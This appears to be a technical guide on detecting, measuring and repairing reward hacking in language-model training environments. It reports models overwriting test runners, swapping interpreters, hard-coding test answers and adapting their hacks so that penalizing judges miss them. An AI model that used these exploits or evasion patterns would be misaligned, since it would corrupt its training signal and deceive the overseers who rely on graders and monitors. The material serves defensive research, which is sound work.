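Some published hack rates count entire training runs. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B ten times in each set-up. They classed a run as reward hacking if responses that used the exploit came to outnumber correct ones, or if correct answers fell below half the original model's rate. "60% of runs" therefore means six of the ten trained models, and is a poor guide to how many of their individual attempts were hacks.

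### Correcting for the detector's errors

Nobody can check every attempt by hand, so the exploits in the numerator usually come from a detector, such as a judging model. The detector will miss some hacks and flag some honest work. Its sensitivity is the share of hacks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest attempts that it leaves alone. If the true hack rate is *h*, the share of attempts it flags is

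observed = sensitivity × *h* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *h*)

Solving for *h* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for errors in medical tests:

*h* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98% flags 80 of a template's 1,000 rewarded attempts. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.68, or 8.8%, which is about 88 hacks. The detector found 62 of them and wrongly flagged 18 honest attempts.

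The two errors nearly cancel out here, but they won't on every template, even with the same detector. An observed rate of 30% becomes 41% when corrected, and one of 2% becomes zero because false alarms alone would produce it. Raw rates therefore understate hacking on the worst templates and overstate it on the clean ones.

The correction adds uncertainty. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. By their variance formula, about 80% of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV. Builders face the same problem if they test a detector mostly on hacks.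 When hacks are rare, labeling many honest attempts is more important than labeling many hacks.

When true cases are very rare, even an excellent detector produces many false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items are true cases and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of its detections are false.

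A detector with low sensitivity creates the opposite danger of missing real hacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judging model that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in a company's transaction agents. On one set of data it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a result near zero from such a detector is uninformative about the true rate. A builder who sees no hacks on a template should therefore check whether the detector would have found one, for example by testing it on confirmed exploits.

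If the observed rate is lower than the expected rate of false alarms, the formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the same correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, set such estimates to zero. It calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers and the detector's measured error rates. A builder could resample whole templates in the same way, so that the interval allows for correlated tasks and an imperfect detector. An estimate of zero doesn't prove a template is clean. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible value may mean the assumed sensitivity or specificity is wrong for the data.

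### One detector, many templates

It is tempting to measure the detector's errors once and use the results for every template. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can go wrong when a judge's accuracy depends on whose work it is judging. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is the denominator of the correction. *J* is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

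On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, one comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. A detector's error rates could also differ between templates. It might spot hard-coded answers in short arithmetic programs but miss them in a large web application. If the builder applies a single correction to both, the web template's hack rate will appear lower than it is.

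The observed hack rate also depends on which model is being trained. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 monitored models that had learned to hack a set of impossible coding tasks. Without access to their reasoning, it caught 86% of the hacks by gpt-oss-20b but only 61% of those by models trained to have a particular character. If both groups hacked 20% of the time and the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest attempts, the observed rates would be 18.8% and 13.8%.

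Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for 200 templates would take a lot of labelling. A reasonable compromise is to measure them for groups of templates with the same kind of grader and similar work, and to label extra attempts from the templates with the highest and lowest hack rates. Where *J* is close to zero, the builder should get a better detector rather than correct the rates.

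### Detectors that get worse during training

A detector's error rates can also change while the model trains. Wong and colleagues built three environments in which Qwen3-4B learned to hack without hints. In the coding environment, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They then penalised attempts that a detector flagged. The detector was either a judging model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

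In most training runs, the model learned to hack anyway. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs where it was measured, as the model's hacks came to include more of the features that misled the judge. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a judge to 29% with one, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. In another environment, where the model wrote biographies and could invent facts, a probe detected 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged in reinforcement learning.

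Penalising detected hacks gives the model a reason to avoid detection. The builder can remove that pressure by logging the detector's results and keeping them out of the reward. Penalising with one detector and measuring with another isn't enough. When Wong and colleagues tested three other judges on the same hacks, the judges' accuracy had fallen by 30% to 34%, even though the model had never trained against them.

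A correction that uses the sensitivity measured before training will therefore underestimate the hack rate just when hacking is spreading. If sensitivity falls from 70% to 30% and specificity stays at 98%, a true hack rate of 40% produces an observed rate of 13%. Correcting that with the old sensitivity gives an estimate of 16%. The builder needs to label a fresh sample of attempts at regular intervals, including some that the detector didn't flag, because any hacks it missed will be among those.

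### Templates with only a few attempts

A template with one hack in two attempts has an observed hack rate of 50%, and one with 60 in 200 has a rate of 30%. The second is more urgent, but sorting by observed rate would rank it lower. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling each template's rate towards the average, more strongly when the template has fewer attempts.

The Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues use for grouped questions can do this. It assumes that the templates' true rates are spread around an overall rate *θ*, with a parameter *d* that is large when the templates are alike. If *θ* and *d* are known, the best estimate for a template with *x* hacks in *n* attempts is

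(*dθ* + *x*) / (*d* + *n*)

This is the same as adding *d* imaginary attempts with an average hack rate. With *θ* = 4% and *d* = 50, one hack in two attempts gives an estimate of 5.8% and 60 in 200 gives 24.8%, so the template with 60 hacks now ranks above the template with one.

However, shrinkage can hide the very flaws that a builder is looking for. In this model, the correlation between attempts on the same template is

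*ρ* = 1 / (*d* + 1)

so setting *d* to 50 assumes a correlation of only 0.02. That suits a family in which each task has its own small faults. If shared exploits are common, some templates will be hackable throughout and others hardly at all. With *ρ* = 0.9, *d* is about 0.11, and the estimate for one hack in two attempts is 47.6%, almost as high as the raw figure.

The builder should therefore estimate *d* from the spread between templates instead of picking a convenient value, and use the shrunken rates only to decide where to look first. A confirmed exploit in shared code needs attention even if it has appeared only once.

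### Setting an alarm

An alarm threshold has to distinguish a real rise in hacking from chance variation. Suppose the detector flags 70% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, attempts are independent, and the builder reviews 100 attempts from each of 200 templates. The table shows how many false alarms to expect if every template is clean, and how often the alarm would catch a template with a true hack rate of 10%.

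| Flags that trigger an alarm | False alarms among 200 clean templates | Chance of catching a 10% hack rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 or more | 10 | 95% |
| 6 or more | 3 | 88% |
| 7 or more | 0.8 | 79% |
| 9 or more | 0.04 | 52% |

A threshold of five flags corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and gives ten false alarms per review. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes two standard corrections for testing many things at once. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *evalci* applies them to comparisons between models, but they work equally well for templates. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is usually the better choice here, because a false alarm only means that someone reads a few attempts unnecessarily, while a missed exploit can spread through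 the rest of training.

Repeated reviews cause the same problem. At a threshold of seven flags, 50 reviews during a training run would produce about 40 false alarms. Requiring an alarm in two reviews in a row removes most of them but delays the response. Another option is the cumulative sum chart, which factories use to monitor quality. After each review *i*, the builder updates a running total:

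*S_i* = max(0, *S_{i−1}* + *x_i* − *b* − *c*)

where *x_i* is the template's flag rate, *b* is its normal rate and *c* is a small allowance for chance. Ordinary fluctuations keep returning the total to zero, but a small, lasting rise adds up until it crosses the threshold.

These calculations assume that false alarms are spread evenly across templates, but they may be concentrated in a few. If a template's tasks require editing a configuration file, a detector that treats such edits as suspicious will keep flagging legitimate work. Raising the threshold for the whole family would then hide real exploits in other templates, so it is better to measure that template's normal flag rate and give it a separate threshold.

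### A sudden rise in reward

Detectors miss hacks, so tracking reward separately for each template is also useful. A shared exploit can spread quickly through a template's tasks while barely changing the overall reward curve. If a template supplies 0.5% of the tasks and its success rate jumps from 20% to 100%, the jump is obvious on the template's own curve, but average reward rises by only 0.4 percentage points.

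When reward on one template jumps, the model may be cheating, or it may have learned to use a tool that only this template requires. The builder can compare the jump with the change in reward on similar templates, then test the same checkpoint on tasks that call for the same skill but use a different grader. The model should improve on those tasks too if it has acquired the skill, but probably won't if it has found an exploit in the original grader.

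The jump may also be brief. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all earn the same reward has no effect on the weights. Once the exploit works every time, the template stops contributing to training, and its reward curve flattens again at a high level. Logging the share of groups in which every attempt passed makes this easier to spot.

Templates that the model can rarely solve need the closest monitoring from the start, and any sudden success on them is also more suspicious. Wong and colleagues trained models on coding problems of different difficulty, without a detector. All the training runs on the hard problems, where the original model solved 20%, ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, only 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This is probably because honest solutions to the easier problems earned enough reward to compete with the exploit.

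### Patterns across many attempts

Some exploits look harmless in a single attempt. For example, if an agent adds a small settings file while fixing a bug, a reviewer might accept it as part of the fix. But if the same file appears in rewarded attempts at 80 unrelated tasks, it can't be part of 80 different fixes. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Stein and colleagues, *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*, which found that failures often become detectable only when someone analyses many attempts together.

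The builder can use provenance records to decide which attempts to compare. For each template, a script can list the files that agents changed, the commands they ran and the text they submitted, then flag items that are much more common in rewarded attempts than in unrewarded ones. Many of these items will be harmless, such as running the tests before submitting, which honest agents also do. The builder can shorten the list by removing anything that appears in the reference solutions or in honest attempts at similar templates.

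Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison using a language model, which read a sample of attempts beside control responses and proposed features that set them apart. After merging duplicates, they scored attempts from all the training runs for each feature and tested which features were associated with the judge's mistakes, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This is how they found the explanations and printed test cases. The correlations with the judge's mistakes were very weak, at most 0.12 in absolute value among those they highlight, so the features are of little use for deciding whether a particular attempt is a hack. They are more useful for showing a builder how a model's behaviour has changed.

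The choice of controls matters most when nearly every recent attempt on a template uses the same exploit, because comparing those attempts with one another will make the exploit look normal. The builder should therefore save a set of attempts from before training began, along with their provenance records, and compare later attempts with those.

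## Repairing a shared flaw and attacking again

After confirming an exploit and tracing it to a shared part, a builder will usually change that part until the exploit stops working. If *G′* is the repaired grader and *e* is the exploit, the builder has then shown that

*G′*(*e*) = 0

but a clean family requires

*G′*(*x*) = 0 for every wrong submission *x*

The SETA task with the virtual display, where blocking one exploit left two others open, shows the difference.

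### What a repair has to pass

A better test of a repair has three parts:

- The saved exploit earns reward on the old version and fails on the repaired one.
- The reference solution still passes on every task that uses the repaired code.
- A fresh attack on the repaired version finds no new exploit.

Running the exploit on the old version first guards against a faulty replay. One of Rajan's scripts installed only the parts of a patch that fitted and dropped the rest without raising an error. A partly installed exploit may fail simply because it is incomplete, and the builder would wrongly credit the repair.

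As in any comparison of hack rates, the new attack should use at least as strong a model, as much information and as many attempts as the first. The attacker should also see the repaired grader's code, because the new checks may have their own flaws.

### One round of patches, then three

Wang, Li and colleagues tested repairs in this way on the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken. They gave a coding agent the working exploit and the list of flaws, and asked it to patch the benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, so a builder who only replayed those would have considered almost every benchmark repaired. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, its hack rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it still found effective exploits.

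Wang, Li and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks that had responded well. After three rounds of patching and attacking, the hack rate was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no exploit in those two. The charts for these experiments show only hack rates, so they don't establish whether the patched graders still accepted honest work.

### Why a shared container resists patching

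A grader that runs in the agent's container depends on the test files, the program that runs them, the language interpreter, the installed libraries and the log of results, any of which the agent may have changed. If a patch restores the test files, the agent can alter the interpreter instead. A further patch that checks the interpreter needs a checking tool, which the agent may also have altered. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that such flaws are "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs to be patched.

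*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the original SWE-bench Pro harness. The harness restored the test files before grading but not the programs that ran them, so an agent could earn full reward by replacing the interpreter without editing any source code. BenchJack's patches worked well on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, so a low hack rate after patching doesn't guarantee that the original design was sound.

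The new version saves the agent's changes as a patch and grades them in a fresh container. This caught several agents that couldn't download a software library and had made a fake one outside their patch. Their work passed in the original container but failed in the fresh one.

A fresh container removes whatever the agent left behind, but the grader usually has to run the agent's code there, and that code can interfere with the tests. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) therefore separate running the tests from judging the results. In one of their tasks, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". Their system, SplitBench, runs the agent's version in one container and sends only its output to a trusted program outside, which holds the expected answer. Even if the agent's code takes over the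 container, it still has to output "ace" to pass and can't just report success.

Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of agents' attempts. Most of the other 22 tasks needed something like a running service or had a speed target.

They then attacked the converted tasks with agents that could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. None of the rest passed because of a flaw in SplitBench itself, and most exploited weak tests that came with the original tasks. This is the best published result for a redesign, but it shows that redesign alone doesn't remove every exploit from a task family.

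Houlamy and colleagues also report that SplitBench accepted none of the 429 attacks written during the conversion, while the original graders accepted 230. This result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because they admitted a converted task only if it rejected all of its attacks.

### Hacker, fixer and solver

Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair with three agents. The hacker reads the grader's code and has up to three tries at passing the task dishonestly. If it succeeds, the fixer edits a copy of the grader to block the exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the edit only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the system reaches its round limit.

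When many tasks use the same grading code, their fixers can also share repairs through a common pool. On KernelBench, the final grader for one task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the hacker and fixer, then attacked the repairs with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested the KernelBench repairs on a single task because all the tasks share a grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 0% when it attacked unaided, and from 62% to 0% when it had descriptions of published exploits.

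On KernelBench, the final version of the repaired grader rejected every honest solution that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. To save time, the experiment had used the reference solution in place of the solver. The reference never uses the standard method for loading custom code, so it still passed when the fixers blocked that method. One fixer noticed the problem and corrected it, but the task later imported the faulty repair again from the shared pool.

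Zhong, Segal and colleagues then had the fixer relax the excessive checks, which restored the honest pass rate to its original 98% without letting the attacks succeed again. Relaxing checks doesn't always keep attacks out. When the fixer relaxed an earlier version from the fifth round, the honest pass rate also returned to 98%, but the success rate of unaided attacks rose from 0% to 61%. The earlier version had looked secure because it rejected nearly everything.

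The test on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks used a language model as the solver throughout. After the repairs, the success rate of unaided attacks by the stronger model fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, and that of attacks based on published exploits fell from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, for instance, the repaired grader compared the agent's calculations with a reference and rejected solutions that made a legitimate change to the method.

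The loop can also stop too early. In a KernelBench trial where the hacker couldn't read the grader and repairs to one task weren't applied to the others, the hacker found no more exploits after two rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 20% of its unaided attacks on the repaired tasks and 52% of its attacks based on published exploits.

### Can a weaker model secure a grader against a stronger one?

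Zeng and colleagues extended the method in October 2026, using the weaker model GPT-5.6 Luna to repair 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They first moved each grader into a separate container, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The fixer could change the grader and the list of files that pass from the agent's container to the grader's.

Each repair had to pass three checks. First, a reviewer confirmed that it hadn't removed a meaningful test or changed the task. The repaired grader then had to accept a collection of known honest solutions. Finally, it had to accept a new solution from a solver that hadn't seen the grader or the reference. This last check caught a repair that left out a file the new solution needed, even though the repaired grader had accepted all 11 known solutions to that task.

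The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did against the original tasks and several versions of the repair. All figures are shares of attempts.

| Version | Unaided attacks | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks after reading the grader | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate container only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Repair loop only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
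| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Both, without the three checks | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The fall from 69.9% to 12.1% required both redesign and repair. With only one of them, about a third of unaided attacks still succeeded. Without the three checks, the grader looked more secure, but honest attempts passed much less often.

The 63.1% matters most for training, because many attempts may uncover some of the same weaknesses without access to the grader's code. The results were weaker on every measure for SETA, whose tasks are made for training. The success rate of unaided attacks by Opus 5 fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, the rate for attacks after reading the grader fell from 98.9% to 74.2%, and the honest pass rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

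Zeng and colleagues also tested whether attacking again after each repair was necessary. In a comparison run, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task, then repaired the task once. With the same checks in place, 24.5% of unaided attacks still succeeded, twice the rate for the full loop.

For example, in a task that involved fixing a calculation in an astronomy library, the hacker disabled a comparison function from another library that the grader used. The fixer wrote a new function, but the hacker found and overwrote it in its next submission. The fixer then built the comparisons directly into the tests. The hacker couldn't have attacked the new function before the fixer wrote it, so no collection of earlier attacks would have exposed that weakness.

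### Repairs that break the task

A repair can fail by rejecting the correct solution. Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block known exploits on SWE-bench Verified, then ran the tests on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some of the tests had simple programming mistakes, and one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behaviour. Adding any of these 65 to a training environment would have accidentally made the task impossible.

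A repair can also leave the exploit working. In one run, Rajan used a judging model to decide whether the new tests blocked the exploits, and 7 of 8 hackable tasks were classified as repaired. When Rajan ran the tests on both the reference solution and the exploits, only 1 of those 7 repairs worked. Across four runs, 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit could be checked by running the test, and 30 of them were wrong. In 14 of those cases the test rejected the reference solution, and in the other 16 it accepted both the reference solution and the exploit.

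Rejecting faulty tests before the judge saw them helped only a little, and execution confirmed at most 2 repairs. This result is hard to interpret because the overwritten results file described earlier had supplied the wrong exploits for most of the repairs.

Rajan later had more success by running every new test and requiring it to accept the reference solution and reject the wrong patch. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith training data. But meeting this requirement only shows that a test blocks a known mistake, and nobody has reported attacking the repaired tasks again.

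### SWE-bench Pro after 404 hours of review

To make SWE-bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues started with 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that audits had flagged in 200 of the tasks, or about two hours per task. When an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. In the final set, every task's reference solution passes and an empty patch always fails.

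Even so, Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from this set. On another 35, it produced a passing patch that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong. One hack used a table of the 16 queries in the tests in place of a program for rewriting search queries. Another was a security option that rejected only the two dangerous inputs in the tests.

The types of repair help explain the result:

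| Main fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fault in the grader or container | Rejects correct work | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something unstated | Rejects correct work | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Rejects correct work | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | Accepts incomplete work | 1 | 33 |
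| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

At least 357 of the 391 repairs (91%) dealt with faults that usually make correct work fail. The engineers did not write new tests for tasks whose tests checked too little, so they discarded nearly all the tasks they found with this flaw. The attack suggests that they missed many more. If the sample is representative, this attacker can hack about 148 of the 642 tasks.

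The repair may still have made the benchmark much harder to hack. Nobody has published the same attack on the original version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The 23 hacks also exploited weak tests, which grading in a clean container doesn't address.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that combined user reports, records of agents' attempts and automated audits to find faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instruction did not match the tests. In 43%, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or web page, and 29% had problems such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

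The repairs raised at least one agent's score by more than 10 percentage points, and the largest gains came from tasks whose tests hadn't matched their instructions. The ranking of 19 agents changed little. These results suggest that the old version often rejected correct work, but they don't show whether the new one accepts incorrect work less often.

Roth and colleagues chose Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the base for their planted shortcuts partly because they expected it to contain fewer unknown exploits. This expectation is plausible but unproven. Rajan found four wrong submissions that had passed on Terminal-Bench 2, and version 2.1 fixes none of the faults that let them through. One submission was a random sampler that failed on skewed distributions, which the grader didn't test.

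Fixing a grader that is too strict can also make it too lenient. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs loosened a text match or accepted a wider range of answers without addressing the cause. A builder should therefore attack the grader again after this kind of repair, even if the original fault had nothing to do with hacking.

### When to repair, redesign or drop a template

Repair is the best choice when the fault is in one check, the agent can't alter the grader, and each new attack turns up less than the last. A fault in code shared by thousands of tasks is worth considerable effort to repair, because one change can fix them all. After changing that code, the builder should run the reference solution on every affected task but can concentrate the new attacks on a few tasks from each template.

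If each new attack finds another way to change what the grader reads, the builder should stop patching and move the grader. Moving it is also better when a patch works only by banning ordinary tools that honest solutions need. The move is easiest before the task family is built, since moving a grader later may mean changing every task and checking that honest solutions still pass.

Some templates can't be repaired by changing the tests. Zhong, Segal and colleagues describe a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test can tell the two apart. The builder has to drop the template unless they can provide an environment where the difference is visible.

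However, dropping every faulty task would be wasteful. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in less common programming languages, kept candidates that seemed repairable and fixed them. Only 68 of its final 202 tasks would have passed an earlier pipeline that discarded any task whose instruction and tests didn't appear to match. After repair, a model classified the instructions and tests as matching in 97% of the 202 tasks, the same rate as for the 68.

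Builders of training environments also have more freedom to change tests than benchmark maintainers do. Dan and colleagues left tests unchanged where possible because changing them alters what the benchmark measures. Training sets don't need to keep scores comparable on a leaderboard, so their builders can strengthen weak tests instead of discarding the task. If the new tests keep rejecting the reference solution or other honest solutions, and the template supplies only a few tasks, replacing the template usually takes less work than repairing it.
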